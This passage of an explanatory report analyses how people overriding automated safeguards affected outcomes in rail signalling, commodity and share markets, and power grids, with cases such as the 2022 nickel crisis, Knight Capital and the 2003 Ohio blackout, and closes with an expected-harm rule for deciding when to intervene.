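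The investigators suggested disabling the substitute signal whenever a train already has a route in the opposite direction. That would probably have prevented this collision while keeping the override available for real faults. Dispatchers at Bad Aibling had used the signal ten other times in the previous three months, and the investigators found a plausible reason for each use.

### Overrides at level crossings

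The early route at Kolbermoor also kept a level crossing closed to road users for longer than permitted, from about 06:38, although the train was not due to leave until 06:45. The crossing had no alarm for long closures. Investigators think one might have reminded the dispatcher of the forgotten route. The dispatcher was setting routes by hand, so this was not an override, but anyone who takes over from automatic route setting can change a crossing's warning time in the same way.

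At Redcar in north-east England, a signaller overrode a red signal protecting a level crossing, and a passenger train hit a road vehicle. RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025) describes how the signaller opened the crossing gates on 1 May 2024 to let waiting traffic through between two trains, then forgot they were open after a phone call and an apparent fault on the signalling panel. The interlocking kept the next train's signal red because the gates were open, but the signaller thought the equipment had failed and authorised the driver to pass the signal.

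The train hit a car at 23 miles per hour, breaking several of the car driver's ribs. The gates were open and the warning lights were off, so the car driver had no reason to stop. The train driver was supposed to approach carefully enough to stop short of an open crossing, but was going too fast. The gates' unusual design also made it impossible to see from the train that they were open.

At both Bad Aibling and Redcar, the person in charge had forgotten something they had done earlier and mistook its effect for a fault. RAIB mentions a similar case at Knaresborough in 2015, where a signaller authorised a train to pass a red signal without knowing that the points beyond it were unsafe, and the train derailed. An unexplained red signal is therefore a poor reason for an override until someone has checked the cause.

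Some British crossings make a hasty override harder. To raise barriers that the interlocking has locked down, the signaller has to break a seal and then press a plunger and the raise button together, which takes both hands. If a failed train is keeping the barriers down, the signaller must also have the driver's confirmation that the train will not move without permission. This confirmation is probably the more useful safeguard, because a signaller who is sure the equipment is faulty will break the seal anyway.

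### Drivers who reset and go

Drivers can override automation too. When TPWS has stopped a train, the driver can reset TPWS and carry on without calling the signaller, a practice known as "reset and go". RAIB's *Report 27/2007* (2007) describes how a freight train at Purley, south of London, passed a red signal by 35 metres on 18 August 2006 before TPWS stopped it. The driver immediately reset the equipment and did not stop again until Purley Oaks station, where a signal had changed to red. Nobody was hurt.

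The call to the signaller matters because the driver may not know why the signal was red. The train's equipment can show that the train has braked, but the signaller can see which other trains have routes ahead. A driver who resets the equipment and continues without calling acts on partial information, as the pilots over Überlingen did.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the Automatic Warning System (AWS) started to brake a train before a temporary speed restriction near Wootton Bassett in 2015. The driver and fireman cancelled the braking after slowing by only about 8 miles per hour, and did not stop the train to call the signaller. Their action also made later brake demands from AWS and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) ineffective, so when the driver failed to slow down enough for a red signal, TPWS could not stop the train.

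Even without an override, train protection does not always stop a train before it reaches a junction. At Sileby in 2021, a rail-grinding train passed a red signal by about 350 metres, although both the driver and TPWS applied the brakes. It stopped on a junction that a train of empty coaches had cleared less than ten seconds earlier, according to RAIB.

### How far the harm spreads

There is less evidence of overrides causing harm far away on railways than on power grids. In these accidents, the people hurt were on the trains involved or on a crossing just ahead. None spread like the European blackout of 2006, because red signals normally stop trains before one failure can lead to another.

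Delays can spread much further, but neither Balfe's experiment nor the observations measured how much delay signallers passed on. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, investigates delays to decide whether it or a train operator should pay for them. But identifying who caused a delay does not show how late other trains would have been if the signaller had acted differently. Researchers could find out by simulating the same traffic with and without the intervention and comparing every train's arrival time, including trains outside the signaller's area. AI tools for rescheduling trains would have to make a similar comparison.

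Investigating delays can also put pressure on signallers. Three weeks before the Redcar collision, the signaller was asked by email about a two-minute delay. The signaller described the email as a reminder not to hold up trains unnecessarily. RAIB did not list it among the causes, but such a reminder could make a signaller less willing to hold a train while they check a red signal.

Signallers' interventions also prevent delays that the software would cause, especially during disruption, though these studies did not measure how many. When RAIB's *Report 03/2020* (2020) came out, Simon French, the chief inspector of rail accidents, said that signallers mostly manage their work successfully through experience and knowledge that official processes do not recognise.

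## What happens in markets when people switch off limits or stop trading programs?

Early on 8 March 2022, staff at the London Metal Exchange switched off the automatic limits on the price of nickel. Over the next 79 minutes, the price rose from $60,000 to more than $101,000 a tonne. The exchange then stopped trading and cancelled the day's deals, so traders who had sold at those prices lost their profits. On 6 May 2010, many US trading firms stopped their trading programs within minutes of each other. Some shares then had almost no buyers, and a few sold for a penny.

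In both cases, much of the harm fell on outsiders. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, by contrast, mostly hurt themselves, although others trading at the same moment got worse prices.

### Orders, liquidity, price bands and halts

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Most orders name a price, and those that find no match wait in a list called the order book. Suppose these buyers are waiting for a share that last traded at $10.00:

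| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 500 |
| $9.95 | 500 |
| $9.40 | 1,000 |
| $5.00 | 1,000 |

Someone who sells 1,000 shares at whatever price buyers are offering gets about $9.98 each, and the price hardly moves. If the firms behind the two best offers to buy have stopped their programs, the same sale goes through at $9.40 a share. If the third buyer has left too, it goes through at $5.00, although nobody has changed their mind about what the company is worth. Waiting buy orders like these make up much of a market's liquidity.

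Under a price band, the exchange rejects orders too far from a recent price. With a band of 5 percent around $10.00, the exchange would refuse to trade below $9.50, and a seller would have to wait for new buyers. A trading halt temporarily stops all trading in a share. Traders can often still enter orders during a halt, so buyers have time to come back before trading restarts.

### Two price bands with one switch

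The exchange's main nickel contract is an agreement to deliver nickel in three months at a price fixed now. A trader who has sold contracts without owning the metal is "short" and loses money if the price rises. Each day, the exchange's clearing house collects cash from brokers to cover such losses, and the brokers collect it from their clients, through demands called margin calls. A trader who is short 1,000 tonnes owes another $10 million when the price rises by $10,000 a tonne. In a short squeeze, traders who can't pay have to buy contracts to close their positions, which pushes the price up further and leads to larger margin calls for everyone else who is short.

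Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange £9.2 million over the events of March 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes two kinds of price band. The dynamic band moved with each new order and limited the gap between one trade and the next, mainly to catch typing errors and faulty programs. The static band was normally five times as wide and was meant to slow sudden price moves, including those caused by genuine trades. It reset once an hour, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025).

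Staff could not switch off the dynamic band without switching off the static one too. Few people at the exchange knew much about the static band, which had never constrained trading in any metal before 7 March 2022. The exchange had never told the market about it, and the internal manual barely mentioned it until March 2021.

The price of nickel had been climbing since Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. Early on 7 March, the price hit the static band. Staff in Hong Kong, who watched the market during the London night, widened the band in steps from $2,350 to $6,000. By the evening, nickel had risen from about $30,000 to $50,300, and several brokers had been late paying record margin calls.

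Senior managers and a special committee in London considered a price limit or a suspension that day and decided against both, but kept the option of suspending the market later. One board member worried that a halt would only leave "pent up volatility" for when trading resumed. Nobody told the Hong Kong team to phone if the price kept rising, but the team received a handover email explaining that London staff had suspended the bands several times during the day and that this could happen again.

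| London time, 8 March | Nickel price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | About $50,000 | Trading opens |
| 04:49 | $60,000 | Staff switch off both bands |
| 05:44 | $70,000 | |
| 06:04 | | Two successive trades, eight seconds apart, differ by $5,300 |
| 06:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 06:33 | $80,010 | |
| 07:24 | | A manager circulates the morning's nickel margin calls, which total $19.7 billion |
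| 07:30 | About $80,000 | Managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| 08:15 | | Trading stops |

The Hong Kong staff suspended the bands partly because traders were phoning and emailing to complain that the exchange was rejecting their orders. They had learned to look for errors and faulty programs, and to let genuine trades through. Over several years, they and their London colleagues had got into the habit of suspending the bands in volatile markets, including tin and copper in 2021. One of them later told the FCA that the price was "decided by the market, decided by the traders".

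The team reported the suspension by email to managers who were not checking it overnight. One board member woke at about 05:30 and saw the price on a phone. The managers who halted trading that morning did not know that the bands were off until about 9 March. The exchange also kept no reliable record of the band settings, unlike the SCATS traffic software, which logs each manual intervention. The exchange did not tell the FCA until 19 May that staff had switched the bands off.

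### Who gained and who lost in nickel

Later that morning, the exchange cancelled every nickel trade since midnight, with a combined face value of $13.4 billion. Nickel trading did not resume until 16 March.

The cancellation helped traders with short positions and their brokers. Anyone who had bought at $80,000 or $100,000 to escape a losing position no longer had to pay that price. The clearing house based margin on the previous day's closing price, so brokers never had to pay the $19.7 billion. The exchange thought several of them would otherwise have defaulted, which could have destabilised its other metal markets.

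The people who had sold nickel that night lost those sales. Insurance Journal's *UK Watchdog Fines London Metal Exchange Over Handling of 2022 Nickel Crisis* (2025) reports that financial firms sued over losses of hundreds of millions. The High Court dismissed claims by Elliott and Jane Street, two of those firms, and ruled that the exchange had acted lawfully, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*. Cancelling trades can also create new risks. A trader who had bought nickel elsewhere and sold it in London would have lost only the London sale, and would still own nickel whose price might fall.

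The suspension also affected companies that had not traded that night. Metal producers and manufacturers use the London price as a reference in their own contracts, and they buy and sell futures to protect themselves against price changes. For eight days they had no current London price for nickel and could not trade nickel futures there. After trading resumed, the nickel market stayed closed during Asian hours until March 2023.

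### Would the bands have prevented the crisis?

The FCA found that the exchange had trained its staff poorly, had no written policy on when to suspend the bands, and had no adequate way to alert managers at night. It concluded that disabling the bands let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. The exchange accepts this, but in its reply, printed in Markets Media's *FCA Enforces First Fine vs Recognised Investment Exchange* (2025), it points out that the FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the underlying disorder. The FCA also agrees that the largest driver of the price swings was very large positions that traders held in private contracts outside the exchange, which the exchange could not see.

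As a rough estimate from the band settings, a price of $60,000 at 04:49, rising at $6,000 an hour, could have reached about $68,000 by 06:08, not $101,365. It could have reached about $73,000 by 07:00, when London staff usually came online. By 09:00, when margin payments were due, it could have reached about $85,000, above the $80,000 at which the exchange already expected defaults. With the static band at its original width of $2,350, the price could have reached only about $70,000 by 09:00. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that buyers pushed the price against the band the whole time.

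Switching off the bands therefore very probably caused the jump to $100,000 and the huge gaps between trades. Whether it caused the crisis is much less certain, because staff had already widened the static band so far that the price could have reached a dangerous level by 09:00 anyway. The earlier widening may have mattered as much as the final switch-off.

Clifford Chance doubts that a slower rise would have changed the managers' decisions, and that is probably right. The managers had not thought that a 66 percent rise in one day, on 7 March, justified a halt, so the same rise over several days would hardly have persuaded them. But a slower rise would have spread out the margin calls and given brokers more time to find the money.

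Clifford Chance also suggests that the bands may have been too tight for volatile but orderly markets, which would explain why staff got used to suspending them. This explanation fits the narrow dynamic band much better than the wide static one, which had never hindered anyone. One switch controlled both bands, so when staff suspended the dynamic band out of frustration, they also suspended the static one.

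When nickel trading resumed, the exchange limited each day's price change to 15 percent. This limit stays fixed during the day, unlike the bands. On 8 March it would have stopped the price at about $55,300. The exchange also began requiring weekly reports of private positions.

### Clicking past 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million worth of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader had typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars, and each unit was worth $7,684. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a price feed was also down, and the software used −1 as the price. The one total the trader checked therefore read −58,000,000, which looked right.

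At 08:56 the software opened a window containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

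| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading program was spreading the sales over the whole day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 09:10. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes. The fall lasted only a few minutes. Both regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales, but a sale of this size on a British public holiday probably caused most of it.

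Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4 percent of the value of what it sold. It also paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Other investors who sold during those minutes got worse prices and buyers got better ones, but neither regulator estimated these amounts. The bank bore most of the measurable harm, largely because its remaining limits stopped about 94 percent of the order by value.

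Some of those limits were weaker than they should have been. One suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistake. The looser setting probably made sense in 2020, but two years later it let more of the order through. The bank's New York desk had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire order. The London desk had only a warning at $100 million, and that morning it showed the total as unavailable because market data was missing.

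The desk covering for an absent monitoring team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but failed to pass them on. The orders were pushing the market down, and the desk's staff were busy answering clients' questions about the fall and phoning around the bank to find out what had caused it.

### The flash crash of 2010

In both 2022 cases, people removed limits and let trading continue. During the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, firms stopped trading to try to protect themselves.

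Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt, and liquidity was already low. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official report, describes how a mutual fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, after 14:32 in New York. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

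High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, took some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them with each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster even though there were few real buyers. The value of waiting orders to buy the futures fell from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

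At 14:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 14:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the original seller. We can't be certain from one event that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway, but the timing is strong evidence that it helped.

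Trading in individual shares got worse at about the same time. Many firms' programs had detected the sharp price moves and paused, as they were designed to do, so these pauses were not overrides. But people then had to decide whether to restart the programs. They told the regulators they worried about faulty data, their own losses and whether their systems could handle the volume. Because prices were falling in so many markets at once, some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

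Firms also worried that exchanges would cancel some of the day's trades, leaving them with only one side of a paired trade. Traders in London faced the same risk after the nickel cancellations. The possibility that exchanges will cancel trades later can therefore discourage firms from trading when the market most needs them.

Some firms restarted cautiously, with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices or smaller orders. Others stayed out completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but could then handle only a few shares. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending them to the exchanges, where those orders competed for the few remaining buyers.

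It was reasonable for any one firm to stop its trading programs, because a firm trading on false prices can ruin itself in minutes. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but that a liquidity crisis can develop if many firms withdraw together.

For some shares, the only buy orders left were at a penny. Market makers, firms that must always quote a price, had placed these orders to meet that requirement and never expected to trade on them. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60 percent away from their 14:40 levels. The exchanges and the industry's regulator, FINRA, later cancelled these trades, but people whose shares had sold at half price got nothing back because the price had not moved by more than 60 percent.

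Of the roughly two billion shares traded in those 20 minutes, more than 98 percent traded within 10 percent of their earlier prices. But outsiders clearly lost money, and the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified that the event had directly affected many people who traded during it.

### One exchange slows and the others do not

The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that briefly slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, so that more buyers or sellers could arrive. Other US exchanges had no such rule. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made the 2010 crash worse. By then, much of the trading in New York-listed shares took place on other exchanges, so traders could avoid the wait by sending their orders to an exchange that was still trading at full speed. With fewer buyers there, those orders could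 push the price down.

Minutes of a joint meeting of the SEC and CFTC (2010), the regulators of US shares and futures, record more of these slow periods between 14:00 and 14:30, before the steepest fall. Some exchanges also declared "self-help", which let them bypass another exchange they considered slow or faulty. This timing is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Sharp price moves trigger slow periods, so the increase may have been an early symptom of the trouble.

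The regulators' remedy addressed the problem in either case. From June 2010, if a large company's share price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every US exchange paused trading in the stock for five minutes, so traders could no longer avoid the pause by sending orders to another exchange.

### Knight Capital removes the working code

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems began sending orders to the market and did not stop. Staff tried to fix it by going back to an older version of the software, but this spread the fault.

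The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg was an old way of doing this, and it used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

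In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the flag still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

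Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code, which seemed the obvious cause, from the seven servers that were working. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and in the old code that flag switched on Power Peg. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the proportion reaching the faulty function rose from one in eight to 100%.

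The old version of the software had been harmless only while nobody was sending flagged orders. Reverting to it left the flagged orders in place, a problem that designers of AI agents also have to solve.

The faulty function received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC (2013) press release instead gives the number of orders as more than 4 million. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million. The SEC did not separate the losses before the rollback from those after it, so the cost of the override itself is unknown.

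Knight suffered most of the harm. Investors had to rescue it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. But its trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC found that some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones.

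Disconnecting the router would have been much safer than changing its code. It carried only a little over 1 percent of US share trading, so the market could probably have managed without it for a morning. Knight would still have been left with unwanted shares, but it would have stopped accumulating more. It had no procedures for when its technical staff should disconnect a faulty system.

Knight also had an early warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The Hong Kong team's emails about nickel went unread for a similar reason.

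### When a coordinated halt helps

US exchanges have had a shared system for halting all share trading since 1988, the year after the October 1987 crash. Before 2020, it had stopped trading only once, in October 1997, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. It stopped trading four times in early 2020, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. Shearman's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) notes that these halts applied across exchanges. During the flash crash, the market-wide halt did not trigger, which left individual exchanges and firms to act separately.

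If every exchange halts together, nobody has to trade in a market that others have just left, which was the main problem in 2010. A firm can pause its program without making things worse for others, and everyone can return at the same time. But the halt must cover the markets where the trouble is. The five-second pause in 2010 covered only futures, and individual shares went through their worst minutes after it.

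Evidence from ordinary trading suggests halts have real but limited benefits. On the London Stock Exchange, halts in single shares may do little for trading in the share itself, but in falling markets they help stop trouble from spreading to other shares. Recent evidence from Japan is more favourable. Pauses there bring in new buyers and sellers and give people time to reconsider the price, which often reverses afterwards. The benefit is largest for rarely traded shares and smaller for very volatile shares that have recently been falling, particularly when the whole market is going down.

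The two sets of results are compatible. In a broad fall, a halt may do little for the halted share and may mainly protect others. But most of this evidence comes from short, automatic pauses in single shares, so we can infer little from it about what happens when a person stops an entire market for days.

The London exchange and the Shanghai Futures Exchange had no shared trading halt for nickel. Shanghai stopped trading on 7 March after a 12 percent rise and again on 8 March after a 15 percent rise, but London stayed open both times. According to the FCA, the London exchange's Hong Kong team asked colleagues in London on 7 March whether they should consider a pause too, who replied that the exchange didn't do that. Some traders use both exchanges to offset their risks, so Shanghai's halts may have sent more buying to London, but the FCA did not measure whether they did.

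How long a halt needs to last depends on why the price is moving. In the 2010 futures market, the price had fallen largely because buyers had temporarily disappeared, and five seconds was enough for them to start coming back. In nickel, many buyers were traders trying to close short positions, and they would still have held those positions five seconds later. The board member's worry about "pent up volatility" was reasonable for short halts in such a market. The exchange needed the eight days to look for the cause of the disorder and agree on a daily price limit, and metal companies had no London nickel market in the meantime.

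## When is it still better to intervene?

On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio could probably have prevented the largest blackout in North American history by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland. They had the authority but didn't use it. In Texas in February 2021, operators did cut power to customers, which kept the state's grid from collapsing, although some of that power had been running gas facilities that supplied power plants. Neither case was an override, because no automated controller was making these decisions, but both help show the harm that can result when operators don't intervene.

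### Successful interventions are rarely counted

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald saw that Allied aircraft needed more armour where returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Planners had wanted to add it where the holes were most common. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, apply the same reasoning to modern flying, where the industry collects a great deal of data on errors that come before accidents and very little on the actions that keep ordinary flights safe.

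Studies implicate human error in up to 80 percent of accidents, but crews also deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in a pilots' union magazine, combines these figures with the number of successful jet flights per accident from 2007 to 2016, which was about 629,000. If crews intervened on 20 percent of those flights, they made about 126,000 interventions per accident, or 157,000 for each accident to which human error contributed. Holbrook and Null (2023) make a similar comparison in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*.

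This ratio overstates how much pilots help, because many of those malfunctions would have been harmless if the crew had done nothing, and the calculation leaves out errors on flights that landed safely. Measuring how often interventions help would require knowing how the same flights would have ended without them. Kramer, who worked on a NASA simulator study of airline crews, writes that little or no quantitative data exists on how many accidents crews avert. The study compared two-pilot crews with reduced crews and single pilots, which can show what a second pilot adds in a given emergency but not how often real flights need one.

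Data on ordinary flights can at least show which findings after an accident mean little. Holbrook's team cites an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 percent fully complied with the published height and route. If a crashed aircraft had strayed from its arrival procedure, that alone would not explain the crash, because almost nine in ten flights in the analysis did the same. Pilots and air traffic controllers also told the team that they consider adapting to routine disturbances part of the job, which discourages them from reporting it.

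Failures to intervene have the same selection problem. Operators have presumably often seen signs of trouble and chosen not to disconnect any customers, and nobody investigated because no blackout followed. The Ohio blackout is therefore good evidence that inaction can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often it is.

### Ohio, 2003: the customers nobody cut off

At 14:14, the control-room alarms failed at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and the operators did not notice. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its emergency limit. The power moved to the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail too. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected another large line, Sammis–Star, because its high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The cascade then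 spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off about 50 million people.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation report, modelled what would have happened if FirstEnergy had cut power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron. The investigators considered 95 percent of normal the lowest acceptable voltage there.

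| Deadline | Amount cut | Voltage at the Star substation | Load on the critical line, as a share of its emergency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:41 | 500 MW | Rises from 91.7% to 95.6% | Star–South Canton falls from 91% to 87% |
| 15:41 | 1,000 MW | Rises from 91.7% to 96.6% | Star–South Canton falls from 91% to 81% |
| 16:05:57 | 1,500 MW | Rises from 90.8% to 95.9% | Sammis–Star falls from 120% to 101% |

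The earlier cut might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was about to touch a tree again, but according to the model it would have kept Sammis–Star in service. The investigators concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts before Sammis–Star disconnected could have averted the blackout, though it would have left Sammis–Star right at its limit. Neighbouring companies also used a lower emergency limit for this line than FirstEnergy did, just as E.ON and RWE used different settings for the Landesbergen line.

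The operators failed to act mainly because they did not know they had an emergency. They had not run an N-1 calculation that afternoon. Neighbouring companies and a nuclear plant kept phoning to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw none on their screens, and one suggested it was "somebody else's problem". They kept separate handwritten logs and rarely told each other about the calls. FirstEnergy had given them no simulator training for emergencies.

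Even a better-informed crew would have struggled to cut 1,500 megawatts quickly. FirstEnergy had planned its load shedding for power shortages, when staff go out and switch off groups of customers in turn. It could disconnect only a few groups remotely and had no automatic scheme for this kind of emergency. Some places in northern Ohio had relays that cut off customers when the frequency fell, but overloaded lines don't necessarily lower the frequency.

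The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, a body that oversees the grids of several companies. Its analysis software was not working properly for much of the afternoon, and the task force found that MISO lacked the clear authority and view of the grid it needed. Two other neighbours discussed cutting power trades by 350 megawatts. This would have taken too long, and it would hardly have helped because most of the power on the overloaded lines was going to local customers.

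### Texas, 2021: load shedding that worked, with a side effect

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas while people were using more electricity for heating. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, could import very little power. Early on 15 February, it began ordering local utilities to cut off customers.

| Time | Total cut ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 1,000 MW | 59.94 Hz |
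| 01:45 | 2,000 MW | 59.82 Hz |
| 01:50 | 5,000 MW | 59.50 Hz |
| 01:55 | 8,500 MW | 59.31 Hz |
| 02:00 | 10,500 MW | Rising, and above 60 Hz by 02:02 |

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the US energy regulator, FERC, and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards, NERC, explains how close the grid came to collapse. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds, and relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation if it had stayed there for nine minutes.

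Without ERCOT's orders, automatic load shedding would have started at 59.3 hertz, so a total blackout was not certain. But the automatic relays might have caused more plants to disconnect by pushing the frequency or local voltages too high, a risk that Spain's load shedding also illustrates. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread. The frequency was falling so fast that ERCOT had very good reason not to wait.

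The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening and lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, and at least 210 people died during the cold spell, mostly from causes connected to the outages. Ice had also brought down power lines, so load shedding did not cause all of this harm.

Some of the cuts also hit gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants and worsened the shortage. ERCOT ordered how much power to cut, but local utilities chose which circuits to switch off. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), an earlier presentation of preliminary findings, reported that utilities had neither listed most of the surveyed gas facilities as critical nor otherwise protected them.

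Freezing caused 44.2 percent of the power-plant failures and output reductions across Texas and the neighbouring regions, while gas supply problems caused 27.3 percent. The gas shortage was also largely due to the weather. Freezing and related problems, such as icy roads, accounted for 58 percent of the fall in gas production. The report gives two figures for the share caused by loss of electricity, 23.5 percent and 21.5 percent. Both include power lost to the weather, and the share due to ordered load shedding is unknown.

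The timing suggests that load shedding caused a fairly small share of the plant failures. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 percent had them before ERCOT cut off any customers. Power losses caused 18.1 percent of the lost gas production in the 24 hours from 9:00 on 14 February, a period mostly before load shedding began, and 21.6 percent on the worst day, 17 February. As a rough estimate, if fuel shortages at power plants had the same causes as the fall in gas production, power losses of every kind would explain about 6 percent of the plant failures, and load shedding only part of that. The cuts therefore made an existing shortage somewhat worse, but they were still the right decision.

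Texas passed Senate Bill 3 in June 2021 to remove much of this side effect. The law set up a committee to map the electricity supply chain, including gas facilities, and required regulators to write rules for listing critical gas sites so that utilities can keep power on at those sites. Only facilities that have prepared for extreme weather can be listed, which makes sense because a frozen well produces no gas even when it has power.

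But each protected circuit leaves fewer to share the cuts. In 2021, utilities already had to exclude hospitals from the cuts and reserve at least a quarter of demand for automatic load shedding. They found it hard to rotate the outages and sometimes cut the reserved circuits anyway, which would have made those circuits unavailable if the frequency had fallen again.

### A rule for deciding

An operator should intervene when the expected harm avoided here exceeds the expected harm caused elsewhere, with both measured against doing nothing. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For an override that trades one risk of an outage for another, the condition is

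(p₀ − p₁) × H > (q₁ − q₀) × R

Here H is the size of the local outage, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities without and with the override. R is the size of the remote outage, and q₀ and q₁ are its probabilities without and with the override.

Suppose an operator in region A can relieve an overloaded line by switching another line, which puts more load on region B. An outage in A would leave 50,000 customers without power for four hours, or 200,000 customer-hours. An outage in B would total 4 million customer-hours.

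| | Do nothing | Switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outage in A | 20% | 5% | 15 points lower |
| Expected harm in A | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 avoided |
| Chance of an outage in B | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points higher |
| Expected harm in B | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 caused |

The operator should switch. On average, switching avoids 30,000 customer-hours of harm in A and adds 20,000 in B, so it saves 10,000. B's total expected harm after the switch is 60,000, but 40,000 of that was there already and shouldn't be counted against switching.

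Now suppose the operator isn't sure what state B is in. There is an 80 percent chance that B's grid is intact, in which case switching adds only 0.25 points to the risk there, or 10,000 customer-hours. But there is a 20 percent chance that B has a line out for maintenance, in which case switching adds 4 points, or 160,000 customer-hours. The expected harm in B is

0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 160,000 = 40,000

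The expected harm in B exceeds the 30,000 avoided in A, so the operator should leave the line alone, even though switching would most likely do more good than harm. The expected harm is this high because the actual harm could be many times larger than the operator's best guess but not much smaller.

The operator could phone B first and switch only if B's grid is intact, in which case switching would save 20,000 customer-hours. Allowing for the chance that the grid isn't intact, the call saves 16,000 customer-hours on average, so it is worth making unless the delay would lose more than that.

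Delay can be very harmful, because the consequences of doing nothing often get worse by the minute. In Ohio, the load cut needed to save the Sammis–Star line grew from 500–1,000 megawatts to 1,500 in less than half an hour, and after that no cut would have stopped the cascade. Knight Capital's losses also grew while its staff looked for the fault instead of disconnecting the router.

Load shedding is certain to harm the operator's own customers, but it may spare a larger group from harm. The 2003 blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts. If both outages had lasted equally long, cutting 1,500 megawatts would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the blackout by just 2.5 percentage points. But an operator who follows this rule will cut off many people unnecessarily. If each cut removes a 5 percent chance of a blackout, 19 times out of 20 there would have been no blackout anyway, and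 the customers will understandably be angry.

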